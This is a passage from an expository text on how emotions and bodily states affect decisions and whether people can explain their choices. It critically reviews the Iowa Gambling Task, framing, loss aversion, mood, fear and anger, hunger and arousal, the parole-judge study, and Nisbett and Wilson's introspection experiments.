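A player who knew deck A well would say that every card pays $100 and that five cards in ten also carry a penalty of about $250. The average result is 100 − (5/10) × 250, or a loss of $25 a card.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first penalty, so a player who favours it early on is following the evidence. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had given that player the best results so far.

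Most players could already identify a good deck at the first interruption, after 20 cards. In general, more players knew which decks were good than chose them. Nearly everyone who chose well could give estimates that justified the choice. The two clear exceptions were a player who seemed to be choosing at random and one who described in words something that was missing from her numerical estimates. The students who answered the original questions gave much the same results as in 1997, so the form of the questions probably explains why the earlier players seemed to know so little.

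These results don't prove that conscious knowledge produced the good choices. Maia and McClelland point out that players might have drawn on the same memories to choose and to answer, without conscious thought affecting the choice. The questions might also have changed how people played. The two groups of students did not differ reliably in how many good cards they took. However, Lin, Huang and Chiu (2022), in *Iowa Gambling Task, Somatic Marker Hypothesis, and Neuroeconomics*, describe a reanalysis of the same data by researchers who suspected that the questionnaires had influenced players by suggestion.

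In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said that the somatic marker hypothesis had never depended on players not knowing which decks were good. It holds that emotional signals help people choose well, whatever they consciously know. They relied most on the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They also asked why these patients had no anticipatory skin responses, if such responses come from conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the injury might stop knowledge from affecting either skin responses or actions.

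The two sides also disagreed about timing. Bechara and colleagues argued that the skin responses began before players had adequate knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that at least 80 per cent of their players knew by card 50 that C and D were the good decks. In the 1997 experiment, there was no statistically significant evidence of larger responses to the bad decks before that point.

Bechara and colleagues were therefore defending the idea that feelings help people act on what they know. If that is right, Anna might have seen clearly that the interviewer was evasive but still needed the unease to turn the job down. The experiment became famous for a different claim, that feelings steer people before they know, and the card game now gives that claim little support.

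### Why the patients keep losing

Bechara and colleagues first described the patients as insensitive to the future. To test whether the patients were instead too fond of rewards or indifferent to penalties, they used a version of the game in which the better decks carried larger immediate penalties and even larger delayed rewards. The patients did badly at this too, so neither explanation seemed to fit.

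Maia and McClelland objected that the original game contains no delay. Each penalty comes with the card that causes it, so even a player who cared only about the next card would do best to avoid the decks with the worse average. They thought the patients' choices were better explained by trouble with *reversal learning*, which means changing a response once it stops being rewarded. Decks A and B look best at first, so everyone has to abandon an early preference to win. In simpler experiments, patients with similar damage learned which of two patterns earned points but had difficulty switching when the experimenters reversed the rule, even though some of them could say that it had changed.

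In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) tested whether ventromedial patients do badly at the card game because they have trouble reversing an early preference for decks A and B. They rearranged the cards so that these decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. If the patients lacked the bodily signals needed to tell good decks from bad, they should have failed this version as well. Patients with damage higher up and towards the side of the frontal lobes also did badly at the original game, but trouble with reversal did not seem to be the reason. Both sides in the dispute accept that these patients may fail because the game also requires working memory.

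Bechara and colleagues replied that a person needs a signal to stop a habit, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland answered that the ventromedial region connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps to select actions, so the signal need not involve the body. To settle this, researchers would have to show that patients who cannot reverse a response have lost a bodily signal, and that this loss causes the difficulty. If any signal that stops a habit counts as a somatic marker, no experiment on reversal could count against the hypothesis.

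### What the skin responses predict

Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) reviewed this research in *The somatic marker hypothesis* and concluded that the theory needed more support to remain tenable. They found reasonable evidence for the brain regions that Damasio had proposed, but thought the card game could no longer provide strong evidence for the psychological part of the theory. Players could work out the payoffs more easily than the game's designers had assumed, the skin responses could be interpreted in several ways, and few studies had tested whether feedback from the body affects choices.

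An experiment by Tomb and colleagues shows why the skin responses are hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results. The experiment made the good decks more variable instead. Players then showed larger responses before taking cards from the good decks, and still chose those decks more often. The responses may therefore reflect how much is at stake on a card. Damasio and his colleagues suggested that the responses were positive markers in this version and negative ones in the original. But sweating is much the same in both cases, so the player would need some other signal to know whether to take the card or avoid it.

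It is also unclear whether healthy people learn to prefer the decks that make money. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) cites a review which found that in 13 of 17 studies, players took cards from deck B as often as from deck D. Deck B loses money overall and deck D makes money, but both carry only one penalty in ten cards. Many players seem to care more about how often they lose than about how much they win or lose overall.

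Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined studies that measured skin conductance in healthy players. Across 15 studies with 1,147 people, those with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better (r = 0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variation). Across eight studies, responses were slightly larger before bad decks than before good ones (r = 0.10, or about 1 per cent).

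The 20 studies in the review scored between 10 and 16 out of 18 on nine quality criteria. None reported calculating how many participants it needed. Higher-quality studies did not give reliably different results. The eight-study analysis showed signs of publication bias, so studies that found no difference may have gone unpublished. Two studies with 12 players each found by far the largest differences, while one study of 445 people supplied about two-thirds of the weight in that analysis and found a difference of only 0.09.

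A correlation between people also doesn't show what happens within a person from one card to the next. Players who are paying attention may both sweat more and play better, even if sweating affects none of their choices. In most of the 15 studies, the researchers subtracted responses to the good decks from responses to the bad ones, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

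Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, addressed the problem by analysing every choice separately. They used existing data from 49 people who had each taken 100 cards. In simplified form, their model was

log odds of a risky card = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × trial + *b*₂ × (player's average response) + *b*₃ × (current response − player's average response)

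The coefficient *b*₂ shows whether people who generally respond more take fewer risks, and *b*₃ shows whether a player chooses differently when responding more than usual. The model also allowed the effect measured by *b*₃ to change during the game.

At the start of the game, a response one standard deviation above a player's own average multiplied the odds of taking a *risky* card by 1.14, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 53 per cent. The effect appeared mainly in the first 30 draws, but the evidence that it changed over the game was inconclusive (p = 0.070). Players' average responses did not reliably predict how they played.

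Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues think this is consistent with Damasio's theory, because an early response might register a risk that players only later learn to avoid. However, the equipment recorded each response just before the player took a card. If the responses before risky cards were warnings, the players took the cards despite them. The players might equally have decided to take a risk and then become excited about it. An experimenter cannot distinguish a warning from excitement using skin conductance alone.

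Researchers have also looked for the effect outside the card game. Jarrett (2017), in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test*, describes three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which people pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, which players lost if the balloon burst before they banked them. People sweated more after a balloon burst, as the theory predicts. But how much they were sweating did not predict whether they would pump again or stop.

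A more direct test is to study people who receive less feedback from their bodies. In 2001 North and O'Carroll gave the Iowa task to people with spinal injuries high in the neck and found that they played about as well as uninjured people. This result is compatible with Damasio's theory, since the as-if loop doesn't depend on feedback from the body, but it suggests that players don't need to feel their bodies react in order to learn which decks to avoid.

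There is good evidence that ventromedial damage makes people worse at the Iowa task, and that some patients choose badly even though they know better. Healthy people's skin responses are weakly related to how well they play, but none of these findings show that the responses cause the choices. Feelings that people cannot explain may still steer them. Zajonc's experiments with melodies and polygons suggest this for slight preferences, but the Iowa task does not show it for decisions about money.

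### Framing and the amygdala

Other studies have looked for emotion in the brain while people make choices that seem irrational. In a 2006 framing experiment by De Martino and colleagues, 20 people chose between a sure amount and a gamble. They gambled about 43 per cent of the time when the sure option was worded as money they would keep, and about 62 per cent when it was worded as money they would lose. The amygdala was more active when people went along with the wording, by taking the sure amount in the first case or gambling in the second. The anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, was more active when they went against it. The researchers took this to mean that people had to overcome an emotional response to resist the wording.

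This is a correlation, and the conclusion depends on inferring emotion from amygdala activity. In 2017 Rosa Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 143 people and compared their brain activity with patterns from more than 8,000 earlier imaging studies. People's brain activity looked most like that of someone at rest when they went along with the wording, and more like that of someone working on a task when they went against it. Li and colleagues concluded that people follow the wording because they put little mental effort into the choice, not because emotion overcomes their reasoning.

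Their sample was seven times as large, and comparing whole patterns is safer than relying on one region. But they too inferred a mental process from brain activity, and someone who makes little effort might still be following a faint feeling. Studying people with brain damage is a better way to test whether the framing effect needs the amygdala. In 2010 Deborah Talmi and colleagues tested two people with a rare genetic disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. Both still showed the framing effect, though they gambled more overall than other people. If this holds for others, the amygdala activity in the scans did not cause the framing effect.

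### Losses

The amygdala may matter more for *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. Most people refuse a coin toss that could win them $20 or lose them $15, although they would gain money on average. De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs offered such gambles to two women with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, and compared them with healthy people of similar age and background. The two women showed almost no loss aversion. They still responded normally to changes in the gambles' average payoff and risk, so they had understood the choices.

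This is evidence that the amygdala helps cause people to avoid losses, because damage to it seems to have removed the tendency. But the evidence comes from only two people, and their disease may have affected their brains in other ways as they grew up. The experiment also doesn't show that healthy people avoid losses because they feel afraid. The amygdala might give extra weight to a loss without producing a noticeable feeling. The result fits the investment game in which patients with brain damage earned more than healthy players.

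### Unfair offers

In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they played the Ultimatum Game and received offers they believed came from human partners or a computer. The insula was more active when offers were unfair, especially when they came from a person. Its activity was stronger before rejections than before acceptances, and people whose insula responded more to unfair offers rejected more of them. Because earlier studies had linked the insula to disgust and other unpleasant feelings, the researchers suggested that such feelings lead people to refuse unfair offers.

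This evidence is also correlational and relies on reverse inference, and deciding to refuse might itself make people angrier. If feelings do cause refusals, people who feel less should accept more unfair offers. Patients with ventromedial damage seem to provide a test, since Damasio described one such patient, Elliot, as feeling very little.

In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found the opposite. A small group of these patients rejected more unfair offers than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere. Koenigs and Tranel pointed out that such patients are often irritable and lose their temper when frustrated, so the injury may have left them less able to control their anger. That is plausible, but it means that researchers have attributed bad choices after the same kind of injury to too little emotion in the card game and too much in the Ultimatum Game. Unless they measure the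 patients' feelings in both games, they can fit either result to a theory about emotion.

Laura Moretti and colleagues later found that ventromedial patients rejected more unfair offers than other people did when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when the cash was in front of them. The patients may have had trouble appreciating money they could not see, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the earlier rejections. Damage to the region seems to have changed people's choices in both studies, but neither study shows that it did so by changing their anger.

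In an experiment published in 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a different part of the brain in healthy people. They targeted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the side of the frontal lobes that is involved in self-control. These participants accepted more unfair offers than people who received a sham treatment or had the same region disrupted on the left, although they still judged the offers to be unfair. Because the experimenters produced the disruption themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause than a scan. It also counts against the idea that people reject unfair offers in a fit of emotion that self-control would normally prevent, since disrupting self-control should then have made them reject more.

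## How far do passing emotions and urges change decisions?

Anna's unease may have come from the interviewer's evasions or from a quarrel at breakfast, or she may have wanted to get away for a cigarette. Researchers have mostly studied these influences separately, and some of the best-known results have held up much better than others.

### Mood and the weather

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often judge something by asking themselves, not always consciously, "How do I feel about this?" In this theory, called *feelings-as-information*, people may mistake a mood that has another cause for a reaction to what they are judging. The main rival theory was that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, and that people judge by those memories.

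Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, describe how they tried to separate the effect of a sad mood from the effect of sad memories. In a small, dark, soundproofed room, 61 students each described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life. Describing a sad event lowered the ratings, except among students who had heard that the room made people tense and depressed. These students had also been dwelling on sad memories, so the memories alone could not explain the lower ratings. The others had apparently taken their sadness as a sign of how their lives were going.

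In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 students, on the first sunny days of spring or during a spell of rain, and pretended to be calling from out of town. Students reported lower satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. According to the original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, naming an outside cause removed the effect of bad moods but made no difference to people in good ones. Schwarz and Clore thought people look for an explanation more readily when they feel bad.

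Larger studies have not reproduced the weather result. The original study split 84 students across two kinds of weather and three versions of the interview, with about 14 in each group. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the reported effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found almost no effect of weather on life satisfaction. An American study of a million people found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

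Schwarz objected that his experiment was about mood, which these surveys did not measure. Yap and colleagues (2017) answered this objection in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, which reports nine tests of whether mood affects life satisfaction. The tests did not show the large, dependable effect that the 1983 experiments had suggested. This also weakens the finding that a reminder about the weather removed the effect, because that finding depends on there being an effect to remove.

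Simonsohn notes that the theory could still be right. People know a lot about their own lives, and may rely more on mood when they know less. The theory also predicts that moods will mislead people more than emotions do, because an angry person usually knows what they are angry about. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into irritation. If so, the quarrel would be more likely to influence Anna in the afternoon than on her way out of the house.

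### Sadness, disgust and prices

Owners usually ask more for an object than other people would give up to get it, a gap known as the *endowment effect*. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein tested whether an unrelated emotion could change this gap. They gave half of their 199 participants a set of highlighter pens. Each person then saw one of three film clips, which showed a boy watching his mentor die, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Afterwards, in what looked like a separate study, the experimenters asked the owners whether they would exchange the pens for various sums between 50 cents and $14. The other participants chose between receiving the pens and receiving the same sums. The experimenters carried out one of each person's choices.

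After the fish film, owners wanted $4.80 on average, while non-owners valued the pens at $3.70. Disgust lowered both prices and closed the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price, so non-owners valued the pens more than owners did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that disgusted people want to get rid of things and sad people want to change their circumstances. When questioned, no participant guessed that the experiment tested the film's effect on prices.

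With about 33 people in each group, these results were fragile. The ordinary endowment effect was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts just differences in the expected direction, and the effect of sadness on non-owners' prices was borderline (p = 0.05).

Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated that last comparison with 111 students, different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 and the others at $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The two studies combined gave a difference of 0.43 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.77). If the true figure is 0.43, a randomly chosen sad person would name a higher price than a randomly chosen person in a neutral mood about 62 per cent of the time. The effect on price was modest even though the film had raised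 students' reported sadness by a very large amount, 2.82 standard deviations.

This is encouraging, but Lerner worked on both studies, and two small studies are not enough to establish how large an effect is. Garg and colleagues also did not test disgust or selling prices.

### Fear, anger and risk

Appraisal theories predict that fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold. The evidence is better for fear. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people and found that more fearful people took fewer risks or thought risks were greater (r = 0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variation). But many of these people had anxiety disorders or were anxious by temperament. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was only about 0.15, or 2 per cent of the variation. With an effect of that size, a frightened person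 would be more cautious than someone in the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time.

The effect was larger in studies with real rewards, which suggests that emotions matter even when something is at stake. However, results varied widely between studies, for mostly unknown reasons. The averages may also be too high. *Credibility of results in emotion science* (2024), an analysis of results from two journals devoted to emotion, found that selection bias and low statistical power were still problems in the field.

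The evidence on anger is less consistent. If anger makes people bolder, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood. In the studies that Wake and colleagues collected, the average difference was instead smaller with angry people (0.13) than with people in a neutral mood (0.25). This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different studies with different methods. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that particular emotions had different effects, but only partly as predicted.

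Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 Americans. The experiments concerned how fearful or angry people generally are, not emotions induced by the experimenters. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organised the peer review, titled its recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024). The difference between temperament and passing emotion may matter, because in *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, a study of Chinese students, induced fear and anger changed risky choices as predicted, but a general tendency to feel them did not.

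An emotion's effect also seems to depend on the kind of risk. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* reports that frightened people were more cautious than angry people about lotteries, but less cautious when the outcome depended on another person. How a job turns out depends heavily on other people, so fear might have made Anna more likely to accept. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017), which reports three experiments, anger from an unrelated source increased risk taking more in men than in women. The angry men also earned more than men in a neutral mood, because the experiments rewarded taking risks.

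### Why a technology people like seems both safe and useful

Feelings about the thing being judged may have broader effects. The more dangerous people think nuclear power is, the fewer benefits they tend to think it has. Yet risk and benefit are different things, and if anything they should rise together, since people are unlikely to keep using a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues explain this pattern with the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their overall feeling about it. Over time, a person associates good or bad feelings with the images that "nuclear power" brings to mind. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* calls these associations an "affect pool", which people consult because it is easier than weighing pros and cons. A person who likes nuclear power consults the same feeling when asked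 about its risks and its benefits, and so rates the risks low and the benefits high.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested whether people judge something's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Time pressure, which should make people rely more on feeling, strengthened their tendency to judge risks as low when they judged benefits as high, and vice versa. Giving people information about only one of the two also changed their judgements of the other.

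Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second test with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short description of each, and rated them again. Some read, for example, that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or motors, which makes it sound less useful but no more dangerous.

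Three of the four predictions held. People who read that the risks were high lowered their estimate of the benefits, those who read that the risks were low raised it, and those who read that the benefits were high lowered their estimate of the risks. But reading that the benefits were low did not make people think the risks were higher.

Information about risk does affect judgements of benefit, but Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling causes this effect. Someone who reads that a reactor is safe might infer, without any feeling about reactors, that its engineers are competent and that it therefore produces power reliably.

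### Vividness and probability

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that people's feelings about a risk can conflict with their assessment of it, and that when this happens, the feelings often determine what they do. The assessment depends on how bad an outcome would be and how probable it is, while feelings depend more on how vividly a person can picture the outcome and how soon it might happen. Feelings respond little to probability because a person can picture a plane crash just as clearly whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million.

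Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee tested this the same year by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of a shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. The medians for the same chances of a $20 fine were $1 and $18. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues take this to mean that people react strongly to a small chance of an emotional outcome, but hardly more strongly as the chance grows.

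A simple formula roughly reproduces these prices. Let *L* be how bad the outcome is in dollars, *p* its probability (above zero), and *k* the share of the reaction that ignores probability:

price = L × ((1 − k) × p + k)

If *k* is 0, the person weights the outcome only by its probability. The shock prices fit an *L* of $10 and a *k* of 0.7, and the fine prices roughly fit an *L* of $20 and a *k* of 0.04. Suppose someone faces a 1 per cent chance of the shock and a 20 per cent chance of the fine, and can remove only one risk.

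| Risk | Worth paying if only probability counts | Worth paying if vividness counts too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a shock | 10 × 0.01 = $0.10 | 10 × (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7) = $7.03 |
| 20% chance of a $20 fine | 20 × 0.20 = $4.00 | 20 × (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04) = $4.64 |

Going by probability, this person should remove the fine, which is 40 times the larger risk. Going by vividness, they remove the shock.

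The formula describes people's answers but doesn't explain them, and emotion is only one possible explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability, but have no number to multiply when the outcome is a shock. They found that people also gave less weight to probability when outcomes were neither monetary nor especially emotional. To separate the explanations, researchers need to compare outcomes that differ in emotional force but are equally easy to price.

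### Hunger, craving and arousal

Loewenstein had written about stronger urges in *Out of Control* (1996). He argued that a visceral state such as hunger or craving makes whatever would satisfy it more attractive and everything else less so, and focuses attention on the present. If the state is intense enough, people may act against what they know to be their own interests. When they are not in the state, they underestimate these effects, an error he later called the *hot-cold empathy gap*.

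Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 with office workers in Amsterdam, who chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and the snack was due to arrive at one of those two times.

| | Unhealthy snack chosen by people who were full | Unhealthy snack chosen by people who were hungry |
|---|---|---|
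| Delivery due after lunch | 26% | 42% |
| Delivery due late in the afternoon | 56% | 78% |

People made some allowance for how hungry they would be, since far more of them ordered an unhealthy snack for the late afternoon. But their hunger when choosing also changed the share ordering an unhealthy snack by about 20 percentage points, even though it didn't predict how hungry they would be the following week. When the snacks arrived, the experimenters let people choose again, and many who had ordered fruit switched to something less healthy. The choices were real and the effect was large, but people who are hungry late in the afternoon may also be tired or bored, which could account for some of the difference.

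The most famous study of the gap is *The Heat of the Moment*, by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein (2006). They paid 35 male Berkeley students to answer questions about sex in private on a laptop, and assigned them to do so either in a normal state or while aroused from masturbating. The students answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). When asked if they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history, the calm men averaged 88 and the aroused men 69. When asked if they would tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of sex, the averages were 30 and 51.

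These differences are large, but they come from fewer than 20 men in each condition, who were answering questions about imagined situations. The aroused men also knew what the experimenters had asked them to do and could probably guess why. The study didn't compare any man's prediction with his own later behaviour, which would be the most direct test of an empathy gap. In 2021 a journal retracted an unrelated paper by Ariely and others because its data had been fabricated. Ariely denied fabricating them. The retraction doesn't show that anything is wrong with the arousal study, but it makes independent tests more important. In a 2016 test using erotic films, Shayna Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues found that arousal increased both men's and women's willingness to take sexual risks, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

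Loewenstein explains the gap by arguing that people remember the facts about a visceral state better than they remember its pull. A smoker who has just finished a cigarette knows that she will want another, but she cannot feel the craving, so she expects to resist it easily. Once a craving has passed, it also seems too weak to explain why she gave in, and "I decided that one wouldn't hurt" seems more plausible. In *Visceral drives in retrospect* (2006), Loran Nordgren and colleagues found that people who no longer felt a bodily drive gave it less weight when explaining how they had behaved under its influence. So if Anna had cut the interview short to smoke, she might later say, and believe, that she stopped because she had heard enough.

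### The parole judges

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether a bodily state caused a decision. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Many people concluded that hunger made the judges rule against prisoners.

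This conclusion holds only if the cases before and after a break were otherwise alike. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that they were not. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

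Andreas Glöckner raised another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be short, and so mostly refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce a substantial part of the decline even if hunger had no effect on the judges.

The researchers also did not measure the judges' hunger, tiredness or mood. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt, as it was with the weather. In experiments that deliberately frighten people, fear accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in how cautious they are, so it would be surprising if missing a snack brought the parole rate close to zero.

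### Which effects are large

| Influence | Likely effect on judgement or choice |
|---|---|
| Rain, on reported life satisfaction | Close to zero |
| Induced fear, on risk taking | Small on average, and very different from task to task |
| Induced anger, on risk taking | Uncertain, and may depend on the type of risk and on sex |
| Sadness, on what people will give up for an object | Small to moderate, but based on two small studies that share an author |
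| Disgust, on prices | Unproven without independent replications |
| Information about risk, on perceived benefit | Reliable, but nobody has shown that feeling is responsible |
| Hunger and sexual arousal, on closely related choices | Possibly large, but based on small samples or hypothetical questions |
| Breaks, on parole rulings | Unproven |

A small average effect can still change a close decision. Induced fear makes people more cautious by about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose it lowered Anna's willingness to accept the job by the same amount, relative to how much it varies from day to day. Fear would then reduce a 50 per cent chance of accepting to about 38 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. On these figures, left-over fear could plausibly have changed her decision if she was torn, but it is unlikely to have made her refuse a job she badly wanted.

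## Can people tell why they chose?

If left-over fear tipped Anna's decision, she could still have explained it accurately to her friend, provided she knew about the fear and its effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave the best-known argument that people usually lack this kind of knowledge. They proposed that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, mostly using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it.

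When a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one. His explanation may well be right. On their theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause comes to mind easily and sounds plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. A man who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, but anyone who saw the punch could give the same explanation.

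Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than outsiders about what they are feeling, planning and paying attention to. Anna knows that she was uneasy and that she thought about the commute. They deny only that she can observe whether either led her to decline.

### Causes that people missed

In the stockings experiment, 52 shoppers chose the rightmost of the four identical pairs almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Another 378 people, judging four different nightgowns, also favoured the ones on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

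In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often, on average, students gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

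When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To see if these students knew or were guessing, the experimenters took each answer and divided the number of students who reported an influence on it by the estimated number who had been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some answers nobody noticed a real influence, while for others many more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one.

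In a third experiment, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version insisted that these features had made them like him less, but they apparently found the features irritating because they disliked him.

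People also reported effects that did not exist. Some students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the corridor, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than anyone else's. Others read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86 per cent said this passage had made the extract more moving, but students who read it without the passage found it just as moving.

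### What the experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They added that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. This makes their selection less of a problem, though the situations may still not be typical.

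They also conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a factor could influence a choice without being its most important cause. In the detergent experiment, for example, if 20 per cent of students gave the intended answer after learning a related word pair and 10 per cent gave it without one, about half of those who said "Tide" after learning "ocean" and "moon" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be a good explanation, but the experimenters could not tell which students these were.

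Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. Experimenters discover that word pairs affect answers by comparing two groups, but each student is in only one group and never finds out what they would have said in the other. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, similarly argued that experiments of this kind, especially when they involve deception, are ideal for making people seem to lack insight into themselves.

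This is a fair criticism of the test, but people make claims of this kind all the time. Anna will never find out what she would have done if the office had been next door, yet she tells her friend that the commute made the difference.

Smith and Miller also complained that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory. If an explanation is wrong, it counts against introspection, and if it is right, Nisbett and Wilson can say that the person's theory happened to fit. But Nisbett and Wilson did suggest a way to tell the difference, by testing whether people explain their own judgements better than outsiders can.

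### Comparing people with outsiders

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Each of four details appeared in only some of the files: that the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. Other people predicted how such factors would affect the ratings without seeing the file.

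| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' predictions were just as accurate. For the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

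That is a sensible standard, but Nisbett and Bellows applied it to group averages. Each correlation in the table is based on only five pairs of numbers, one for each detail. With five pairs, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader knew which way it had affected her. Their reports would average out to no effect. An outsider who guessed that coffee makes no difference would match that average exactly but be wrong about every reader. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

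A more recent objection is that the stockings experiment did not test introspection. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this argument, introspection should reveal a shopper's comparison of the stockings, but not how the stockings' position affected that comparison. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it later.

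This may defend introspection, but not the explanations people give for their choices. When Anna's friend asks why she turned the job down, the friend wants to know what led her to do it. If Anna can't find that out by introspection, she has to base her answer on something else.

### A hundred choices between homes

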